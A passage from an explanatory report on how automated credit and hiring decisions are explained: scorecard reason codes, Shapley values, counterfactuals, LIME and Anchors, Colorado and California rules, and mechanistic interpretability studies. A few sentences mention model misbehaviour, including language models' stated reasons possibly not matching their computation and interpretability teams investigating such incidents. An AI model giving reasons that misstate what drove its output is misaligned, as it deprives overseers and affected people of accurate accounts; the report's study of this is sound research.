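| Recent enquiries | 35 | 40 | 5 | 30 | None (5 above) |
| **Total** | **145** | **300** | | **205** | |

If the lender compares the applicant's points with the maximum, the main reason for refusal is credit use, because that is where the applicant missed the most points. If it compares them with the average applicant's points, the main reason is payment history, because that is where the applicant fell furthest below the average. Neither calculation is wrong. Most applicants lose a lot of points on credit use, where the average is only 40 out of 90, so this applicant's low score there is less unusual than it looks.

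Under the Official Interpretations, lenders may compare an applicant's points with the average for all applicants or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two named methods can give different results. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 66 points for payment history, 38 for credit use, 46 for account age and 31 for enquiries, or 181 in total. Our applicant is 6 points below these averages on payment history, 18 on credit use and 16 on account age, so the main reason is again credit use.

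The choice of baseline matters less if the lender lists three reasons, because all three calculations produce the same three in a different order. But if a model has dozens of features, the baseline can determine which ones appear in the letter. It can also change what the applicant does next, because someone told about credit use can pay down a card, while someone told about payment history can do little except pay on time and wait.

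Neither main reason fully accounts for the refusal on its own. Average points for payment history would raise the applicant's total to 170, and average points for credit use would raise it to 165, both still below the 180 needed. With average points for both, the total would be 190.

### Sharing out the points when features interact

On a scorecard, each feature adds its points regardless of the others, so once the lender has chosen a baseline, it only has to subtract the applicant's points for each feature from the baseline's. In more complex models, one feature's effect can depend on another. High credit use might count for more if the applicant has also paid late, so credit use has no fixed number of points.

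Suppose a model gives a baseline applicant a score of 200. Changing only payment history to the refused applicant's value lowers the score to 180, and changing only credit use lowers it to 170. Changing both lowers it to 145. The separate changes lower the score by 20 and 30 points, but together they lower it by 55, which leaves 5 extra points to divide between the two features.

The order in which we make the changes affects the answer. If A comes first, it costs 20 points and B then costs 35. If B comes first, it costs 30 and A then costs 25. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

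- A's share is (−20 − 25) / 2 = **−22.5**
- B's share is (−35 − 30) / 2 = **−32.5**

The shares add up to −55, which is the whole difference between 200 and 145.

Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. SHAP, a widely used technique for explaining models, treats features as the players. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the share of feature *j*, which in slightly simplified notation is:

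$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of features that leaves out *j*, including the empty group. |*S*| and |*F*| are the numbers of features in each. *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when we know only the applicant's values for the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when *j* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. With two features, both fractions are one half, which gives the averages above.

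Shapley values have four properties that make them attractive for dividing up a score:

- The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.
- Two features that make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- A feature that makes no difference to any group gets nothing.
- If a score is the sum of two models, a feature's share of the total is the sum of its shares in each.

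No other method has all four properties. But these properties describe a fair division and don't identify which feature caused the loss of the extra 5 points. The applicant lost those points only because both features were bad at once, and splitting them equally is a convention.

A lender that switches from subtraction to Shapley values still has to choose a baseline to compare the applicant with. The points in the four-feature scorecard add up, so its Shapley values are the same as the gaps in the table. Payment history gets −25 and credit use −20 when the baseline is the average applicant, but −40 and −70 when it is the maximum.

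The lender also has to decide what to assume about the features outside *S*. Popoola and Sheppard's version averages over people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. This can give a share to a feature that the model never uses. For example, if people who have moved house recently tend to use more of their credit, a recent move lowers the expected score. A notice that gave "length of residence" as a reason would then break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. The lender can avoid this by drawing values for the other features from the whole population, whatever the values in *S*. But the model then has to score implausible people, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old account, and its scores for them may mean little. Other attribution methods can produce different rankings.

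The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so software often estimates the values. FastSHAP, one method that Popoola and Sheppard describe, trains a separate neural network to predict them. The reasons in the letter may then come from one model's estimate of another model's behaviour. The CFPB wanted lenders to validate this kind of approximation.

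### From attributions to a short list of reasons

A model with 40 features has 40 Shapley values, but a notice usually gives only a few reasons. The Official Interpretations set no maximum but say that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

To choose the reasons for refusal, a lender first drops the features that raised the score. In the example, the applicant did better than average on recent enquiries, so they can't be a reason for refusal on that baseline. The lender then groups related features, ranks the groups and takes the top few. Each group has a reason code, which stands for a standard phrase such as "proportion of balances to credit limits too high", and the lender puts the phrases for the top groups in the letter.

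Grouping features can change the ranking of reasons. Suppose late payments lower an applicant's score by 15 points, while three measures of card borrowing lower it by 8, 7 and 6. If the lender ranks features separately, late payments come first. If it combines the three measures under "credit use", they lower the score by 21 points together and rank first. Combining them is reasonable because an applicant gains nothing from reading three versions of the same reason. But a group can become so broad that the applicant learns nothing specific from its name.

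The refusal letter omits most of the information in the lender's calculation. A reason that lowered the score by 70 points looks the same as one that lowered it by 7. The letter doesn't show how far the applicant was from the cut-off, or which baseline and feature values the lender used. If two features lowered the score mainly in combination, the letter lists them as if they were independent. A lender can leave out all of this and still comply, because the law requires the principal reasons but not the calculation behind them.

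That makes the reasons hard to check. A lender that wants to leave out an embarrassing feature could look for a baseline or grouping that moves it down to fifth place. This would breach the rule against omitting a principal reason, but the applicant would struggle to detect it from the letter. They would need the model, the data and the lender's method of ranking reasons.

### State rules beyond credit

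Outside lending, the FCRA also entitles job applicants and tenants to a notice, but only if the company used a consumer report. Two states' rules on automated decisions go further and are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026 and that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The duty to explain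 can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must give the person affected a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can ask how to correct inaccurate data, but not scores, predictions or opinions. They can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not default to the system's output.

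The statute requires the deployer to describe the system's role, but unlike ECOA it does not expressly require the principal reasons for the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn that software ranked their CV and that the ranking affected the outcome, without learning why they ranked low. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the statute does not give the applicant the same right. The deployer can withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so. The applicant cannot sue under this law because only the state's attorney general enforces it.

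For borrowers, the Colorado law mainly adds to the federal notices. A lender that already sends ECOA and FCRA notices does not have to send a third if those also satisfy the state's requirements. An ordinary federal notice probably won't, because it need not mention that an automated system influenced the decision, but the lender can add a short statement to it. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. The law instead entitles people to the categories and sources of the data, and to instructions for requesting the data itself.

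The legislature left the details of the disclosure to the attorney general, whose office published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised version on 6 October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply, and asked for at least twelve more months. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has now adopted the rules, which expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

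California's regulations apply to fewer decisions but require more explanation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules as of 20 November 2026. California's cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and exclude insurance and public benefits. For the rules to apply, the system must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

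Where the rules do apply, the company must tell people, before it uses the system, which categories of their data affect the output and what role any human has. People can later ask how the system processed their data, including the system's parameters and its output about them, and how the company used that output. The company must also let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to someone who can overturn it, with exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions systems.

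If a program ranked a job applicant's CV and a manager then rejected the applicant, they would probably get a notice in Colorado. In California, the applicant would get one only if the manager had done little more than accept the ranking. But if the California rules applied, the applicant could ask for the ranking and an explanation of how the program produced it.

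## What feature-based explanations can and cannot prove

A US refusal letter lists only the features that counted against an applicant. Other methods describe a change that would have reversed the refusal, or show whether each feature raised or lowered the score. All of these methods work by changing a model's inputs and observing its output. The resulting explanations help an applicant who wants to qualify next time, but they are much weaker evidence for someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake.

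### How counterfactual explanations work

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It keeps the copies that the model approves, measures how far each is from the real application, and reports the closest one it found. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that this method takes little computing power, works with any type of model and gives a result that most people can understand.

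The applicant from the previous section scored 145, and the lender required 180. They had 60 points out of 100 for payment history, 20 out of 90 for credit use, 30 out of 70 for account age and 35 out of 40 for recent enquiries. Another 35 points for payment history, credit use or account age would have reversed the refusal, as would 20 more for credit use combined with 15 more for payment history. These explanations are all true, but they imply different advice for the applicant.

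The applicant sees only the "closest" of these changes, and which one that is depends on how the lender measures distance. As a share of the maximum, 35 points is 35% for payment history and 39% for credit use, so payment history is closer. But lenders can also divide each change by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ. If that is 15 points for payment history and 25 for credit use, the changes are 2.3 and 1.4 standard deviations, so credit use is closer.

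### How LIME and Anchors work

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to work near one applicant:

1. The software invents many applicants who resemble the real one.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the results.
3. It fits a linear formula to those results, with one weight per feature.
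4. It reports the weights as the explanation.

A positive weight in LIME's formula means that, near this applicant, a higher value for the feature tends to raise the model's estimate. The average squared gap between the formula and the model shows how well the formula approximates the model. LIME is meant for models in which a feature's effect varies from one applicant to another. It adds nothing to a scorecard, which is already a simple sum.

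Anchors produces a rule that is enough, or almost enough, to determine the decision. Anyone with our applicant's points for payment history, credit use and account age would be refused however few enquiries they had made, because they could not get more than 150 points. That rule has a precision of 100%. A shorter rule mentioning only credit use and account age would hold for most people, but someone with nearly full points for everything else could reach 190 and pass.

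### Recourse and contestability

A refused applicant can accept the decision and try to become a better risk to get the loan later, or argue that they were a good enough risk all along. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the first recourse and the second contestability. An applicant who contests the decision needs evidence that the lender got it wrong. Huang and Grote add that the applicant has to find the error, whereas developers have to show that the model as a whole is reliable.

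To say what counts as an error, Freiesleben and colleagues compare the lender's actual decision with two standards:

- A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the lender cares about, which is whether this applicant would repay.
- A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the applicant's true features justify, given the level of risk that the lender has chosen to accept.

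In symbols, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

$$d^* = y, \qquad d = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \hat{d} = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

The first expression is the normatively correct decision, where *y* is 1 if the applicant would repay. The second is the epistemically correct decision, where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's true features *x*, and *τ* is the lender's threshold. The third is the actual decision, which relies on the model's estimate of the probability and the data in the lender's files, either of which can be wrong.

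Suppose the lender requires at least a 90% chance of repayment, and 80% of people with the applicant's true features repay. Refusing the applicant is epistemically correct. But if this applicant would have repaid, the refusal is normatively incorrect. The lender accepted such mistakes when it set its threshold.

"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aims, so a decision can meet both standards and still be unfair. The paper uses these standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender that cares about its own rules should correct a decision that breaks them. This reasoning is less convincing when the lender loses little by turning away a good customer. The paper acknowledges that its account assumes the two sides want the same thing, which is often untrue.

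### Why an absurd explanation does not prove the refusal wrong

Many scholars have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by letting them compare the explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example that seems ideal for this. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the German Credit dataset, which describes 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. They put no limit on the number of questions. Then they searched for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, changing one feature at a time.

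The decision tree refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money made someone a better risk.

If two almost identical people should get the same answer, one of the model's two decisions is wrong. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal at 1,344 was right. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the applicant was wrongly refused.

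A LIME weight with the wrong sign proves even less. Suppose the lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Two applicants have true chances of 55% and 65%, and the model estimates 90% and 70%. The model ranks them in the wrong order, and LIME would show this, but the lender was right to approve both.

Anchors can conflict with a rule that an experienced banker would use. In the German data, a second, simpler tree refused all 83 people in its training data who had loans of more than about 31 months and a particular current-account status. Ten people fell under both this anchor and a hypothetical banker's rule that people with long loans and good savings should be approved. If the banker is right, the model was wrong about those ten. Other applicants learn from this only that the model makes mistakes. The ten have a good case, but the banker's rule and their refusals prove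 it without the anchor.

All of this assumes that common sense is right, and sometimes it isn't. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old. Very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so higher income doesn't always mean lower risk.

The logic holds for any model, but the example is little evidence of how often lenders' models behave so strangely. The large tree was meant to represent an overfitted model, one that has learned the quirks of its training data. It was correct for 68% of the people in the test, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. An absurd counterfactual can't settle a dispute, but it is a good reason for someone at the lender to look at the case again.

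### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case: predictive multiplicity, incorrect data and neglected overruling evidence.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. It arises because training a model involves choices that the data can't settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the starting point of a random number generator. Suppose our lender trains 100 models in the same way, all of them pass its tests, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve. Either 40 or 60 of the models must be wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This assumes that the applicant's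 data are right and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. Agreement among the models would not prove them right, because they could all share the same mistake.

A split like this shows that the refusal is fragile, but 60 of the 100 models still produce it. Models will often give different results for people close to the cut-off, and a lender that approved all these people would in effect lower its cut-off. Human review therefore seems a better response than automatic approval.

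An applicant has a much stronger case when the data are incorrect. Suppose they got only 20 points for credit use because another lender had not reported the limit on one of their cards, and the correct figure is worth 60. Their total rises from 145 to 185, so the lender should have approved them under its own rules. The lender could dispute this only by questioning its own scorecard. To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the data and find out what score the corrected data would get. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, and Huang and Grote propose much the same. For a scorecard, the table of points would be enough.

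Overruling evidence is information that the model never considers. For example, our scorecard has no feature for savings. If the applicant has enough savings to repay the whole loan, the refusal may be correct given the four features but wrong once savings are considered. The paper proves that, if predictions are as good as the available evidence allows, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the lender has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to explain why they matter, and an employee has to decide how much.

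According to the paper, the GDPR arguably gives people access to all of this evidence already. This claim is most convincing for the data, which people can request and have corrected, and for extra evidence, because Article 22 lets people give their point of view. It is doubtful for predictive multiplicity. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in October 2026 that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness, and a lender would surely argue that a count of disagreeing models is such information. In Germany, the new duty to disclose a score's informative value may be a better basis for requesting that count.

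### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision without any of them being faulty, because they answer different questions. For our applicant, Shapley values measured against the average applicant rank payment history first, while a counterfactual search that measures changes in standard deviations picks credit use.

The same method can also explain the same decision differently each time it is run. LIME generates its neighbouring applicants at random, so a second run uses different neighbours and may produce different weights. Some counterfactual software starts its search from a random point, so it may also reach a different answer. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that methods tend to give widely different results and that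 the results are sensitive to the user's settings.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten methods on a scale from 1 to 5. One criterion was stability, meaning that similar people, or the same person after a trivial change in the data, get similar explanations:

| Method | Stability | Names only features that matter | Leaves out no feature that matters |
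|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Anchors | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 4 | 5 | 5 |

These scores are judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the authors then reviewed the research literature and changed every one. The scores are useful for ranking the methods, but a lender can't use them to work out how often its own explanations would change. SHAP's top marks are for exact values, which software often estimates. A method with a high stability score still requires a choice of baseline, and that choice was enough to change the main reason for our applicant's refusal.

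An organisation can also make its explanations look better than its model really is, and outsiders find this hard to detect.

### When a local explanation carries any information

Günther and colleagues ask what someone can learn from an explanation if the lender is honest and the software works perfectly. Before getting an explanation, our applicant knows only that the model refused them, and a huge number of possible models would have done that. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways those models could treat other people.

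Whether an explanation is informative by this test depends on what the applicant already knows about the model. If, for all the applicant knows, the model could be a decision tree of any size, ordinary counterfactuals and Shapley values are uninformative. A counterfactual gives the model's decision for one altered application, but a complicated enough tree could decide every application close to it differently. No finite number of additional explanations solves this problem. If the applicant knows a limit on the number of conditions the tree checks for each person, the same explanations become informative.

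An applicant who knows that the lender uses a scorecard can infer that if 35 more points for credit use would have been enough, 40 would have been too. The person who asked for 1,344 can't reason this way, because they know that the tree would have approved 1,382 but not whether it would have approved 1,400.

There are two exceptions. A counterfactual is informative about any tree if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because every closer application must also have been refused. Most software can't guarantee this because it doesn't search every possibility. A rule from Anchors is also informative about any tree if its precision is exactly 100%.

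The negative results are stricter than everyday reasoning because they count only what an explanation rules out with certainty. They don't address what someone could conclude with high probability. The positive results use a weak standard. The large tree in the German example was 16 questions deep, so it could have had up to 65,536 endpoints. For a tree of that depth, the proof for ordinary counterfactuals shows a difference only in a sample of about 65,000 people, so an explanation can be informative in the mathematical sense but useless to an applicant.

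A lender should therefore give some information about the model along with the explanation, such as how simple the model is or how much the applicant's data could change before the explanation stopped being true.

### Legal requirements and partial explanations

Legal researchers have also found shortcomings in these methods. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability. Each field needed explanations with different properties, and current methods did not fully meet the requirements, mainly those for correctness and for estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars explanations from current methods and could not conclude that any of the methods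 complied with the GDPR.

Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but the people affected gain nothing they can use. He points to research in which lawyers saw texts with marks on the passages that had most influenced a model's classification. The lawyers were used to facts and arguments and did not know what to make of the marks. *An uninterpretable right* makes the related objection that counterfactuals don't connect a statistical inference to a reason why the decision was legitimate.

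Górski is right that a list of weights does not justify a decision. But even though lawyers had trouble with marked-up text, a borrower may still be able to use the statement "credit use: 83%". Górski also accepts that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, and the applicant can then use that evidence in court.

Counterfactuals are particularly good evidence that a model uses a particular feature. If the lender changes only the applicant's age from 55 to 50 and its actual model switches from refusal to approval, the model uses age. In Germany, where section 37a bans age from credit scores, that would point to a breach of the law whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument doesn't affect this, because they set aside ethical objections such as discrimination. A LIME weight for age would be weaker evidence because it comes from an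 approximation of the model.

A counterfactual explanation mentions only the features it changes, so a letter telling an applicant that different credit use would have changed the decision is not evidence that the model ignores age.

Partial explanations can also expose wrong data, but whether they do depends on which part the applicant gets. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data. In our example, "You needed 35 more points for payment history" is true, but it would not lead the applicant to the missing credit limit. Although the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal would do better with a list of the data the lender used.

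## Mechanistic interpretability and models' own stated reasons

Counterfactuals, LIME and Shapley values only test a model from the outside, while mechanistic interpretability tries to trace the computation inside it. Language models, unlike scorecards, can also write out reasons for their own decisions. The evidence so far is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on either traced computations or stated reasons in a dispute, although both seem to bring us closer to the real cause of a decision.

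### How researchers find a circuit

A language model passes text through many layers of calculation. Components called attention heads move information between words, and blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each word. A circuit is the set of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They asked it to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model rates the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of these sentences. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the name that is left. The researchers found groups of heads that do roughly this:

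1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this signal to steer the final group away from "John".
3. The final group attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

They found these heads by working backwards from the answer. For each head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's signal with the one it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that head mattered. They then looked for the earlier heads that influenced it. This kind of experiment, called an intervention, gives better evidence of cause than observing that a head is active whenever the model gets the answer right.

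The finished circuit has 26 attention heads. To test it, the researchers replaced the signals from the heads outside the circuit with averages that carried no information about the names, and the circuit could still do most of the task. But it failed their hardest tests. Some heads take over the copying only when the usual ones are switched off, and others make the correct answer less likely. The researchers also left the blocks of neurons largely unexplained, although the model can't do the task without them.

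In larger models, a single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so researchers build a more readable copy of part of the network, in which units often correspond to recognisable concepts. They call these units features. These features are inside the network, unlike the features in a lender's scorecard, which are inputs such as income or late payments.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million such internal features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also contributed to "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California"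 ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

It is also one of the successes. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small part of what the model was doing. The readable copy is imperfect, and their method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to one word and not another. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists similar problems. Circuits found with such copies may cover only part of the mechanism, and the graphs can be so large that researchers have to prune or condense them to understand them.

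### What a perfect circuit account would leave out

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rate CVs out of ten and rejects a candidate who scores 6. Suppose also that researchers have solved every problem above and can trace each step from the CV to the score. They find that the model marked the candidate down because the CV did not mention a required certificate.

This explanation could be entirely correct and still miss most of what went wrong, which the researchers could not find by studying the network. The certificate was on the second page, which the employer's software lost when it converted the file. The cut-off was 7, up from 6 a month earlier, because the manager had time for only five interviews. Company policy made the certificate compulsory, although several people already doing the job don't have one. A recruiter was supposed to look at borderline cases but rejected them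 all with one click.

| | Circuit account | Employer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | The computation that produced the 6 | The decision to reject this candidate |
| **Audience** | Researchers and developers | The candidate, a regulator or a court |
| **Standard of proof** | Interventions change the output as the circuit predicts | Records support the account, and it satisfies the relevant law |
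| **Who can check it** | Specialists with access to the inside of the model | Anyone with the decision record, sometimes with an expert's help |
| **Can it justify the decision?** | No, though it can discredit a stated reason | Yes, if the reasons are good ones and the employer acted on them |

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) criticises circuit research for producing findings, such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together", that are too obscure even for a developer trying to fix a fault. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. Similarly, a rejected candidate needs to know whether the certificate affected the decision.

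Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need the model's weights and internal signals, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private. An employer that rents such a model online usually couldn't trace a circuit itself to check the model's account, and the candidate would have even less chance.

Organisations may not need to identify a model's circuits to comply with the law. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that current explanation duties mainly concern systems and decisions. For AI agents that work through many steps, it predicts that compliance will depend on reconstructing the inputs, approvals and outcomes.

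In a dispute, circuits could matter most for the last row of the table. If researchers showed that the model had inferred the candidate's sex from a first name and lowered the rating because of it, the employer could no longer claim that the certificate was the whole reason. Even if they instead confirmed that the rating depended on the certificate, someone would still have to defend the policy.

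### Would two analysts give the same explanation?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and Article 86 entitles affected people to an explanation of the system's role in decisions about them. A provider might want to use circuits for both. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would make the same statement.

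The test used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. An analyst looking for a circuit has to make seven choices:

- the search method
- how to switch components off
- which altered sentences to compare with
- how to measure performance
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and planned to run all 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

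A fixed computer program translated each circuit into a standard statement. Mahale avoided using a language model for this because variation in the model's output would have made the result less clear. For someone overseeing the system, the statement gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible claims. For an affected person, the statement starts with the part of the input that mattered most.

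The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and located in early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it is sparse and located in late layers. These claims contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task.

The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

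Here *n_c* is the number of analyses that gave claim *c*, and *N* is the total, 7,561. Because *N* is so large, the fraction is almost exactly the sum of the squared shares. Both analyses in a pair give the most common claim 16.9% of the time and the second most common 8.1% of the time. The other seven claims add less than two percentage points, so a pair agrees about 26.8% of the time and disagrees 73.2%.

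Mahale proposes that evidence should be fit to file only if the most common claim's share is at least 1 minus the tolerance. A regulator that tolerated 20% disagreement would require a share of 80%, and one that tolerated 5% would require 95%. The most common claim's share is 41.1%, so the evidence falls well short of either threshold. The simplest statement for an affected person also fails. It has only two possible versions, and the more common one has a share of 72.9%. Pairs disagree 39.5% of the time, and the highest possible rate with two versions is about 50%.

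Would agreeing on a standard method solve the problem? The control results suggest that it would help, but not enough:

| What the analyses have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Only the model, task and software | 73.2% |
| The same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| The same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Circuits do carry some signal, however. Mahale compared them with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. Before Mahale limited the comparison to equal sizes, the random sets had looked more consistent, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because large random sets touch every component in the model and so all produce the same claim.

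It would hardly matter which circuit an analyst found if the different circuits did the same job, so Mahale checked whether pairs of them got the same sentences right. The pairs agreed on about 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. The median pair also shared only 4% of its connections.

The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often two real analysts would disagree. It weights every combination of settings equally, whereas analysts tend to copy each other's usual settings, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The 27.1% figure is a fairer measure of disagreement about where in the network the behaviour lies. But a regulator could hardly accept evidence that changes in more than a quarter of pairs, just as a refusal letter is less convincing once you know that another reasonable baseline would have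 changed the main reason it gives.

The bigger doubt is how far the result generalizes. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second small model when the paper appeared in August 2026. The claims are also mostly about layers, which are of little interest to someone rejected for a job. A claim such as "the model relied on the candidate's sex" might be more or less stable, but the study didn't test one.

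### The case for looking inside anyway

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues for using interpretability in legal review of US government agencies. The benchmark is human officials rather than a perfect explanation. When an official refuses a disability claim, nobody can check whether the written reasons match the thinking behind the refusal. Psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements, so the official may not know either. Courts therefore demand records and written reasons, but these show only what officials say they did, and experienced officials learn to write reasons that will survive review.

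People can inspect a neural network in ways they cannot inspect a brain. Caputo suggests that overseers might one day find a pattern of activity associated with pretext, or confirm that a model really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public. Judges could check that specialists had done a suitable analysis, much as they now check that an agency has done the right scientific studies, without having to interpret the network themselves. If this worked, agencies might need less of the paperwork that stands in for direct review of their reasoning.

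Caputo calls this speculative and acknowledges that current techniques give limited insight into large models. The comparison with officials is still fair, since it would be odd to reject an imperfect method while accepting reasons that nobody can check. But being able to inspect a system's internals is an advantage only if different people reach the same conclusion about them. An agency with several defensible analyses could pick the one that suited it, just as the experienced official picks the wording that will survive a challenge.

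Interpretability researchers have also moved away from complete accounts of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's team describes a substantial shift over the past year from fully decomposing networks towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. Some of this work resembles what Caputo has in mind. The team investigates incidents of model misbehaviour and tries to work out what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its actions. For now, though, the investigators work for the company that built the model, so they don't provide the independent check a court would want.

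Courts would also need some way to tell good interpretability research from bad, and peer review isn't enough. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

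Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would keep posting replications, failed experiments and criticism after a paper comes out. Experts would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors, who would also trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The paper gives some early examples of guidelines:

- Run the method on a random model and check that the supposed finding disappears.
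- Test the explanation on new and altered inputs, and report the cases where it fails.
- Use several sets of altered prompts and record how much the result changes.
- Follow any correlation with an intervention.

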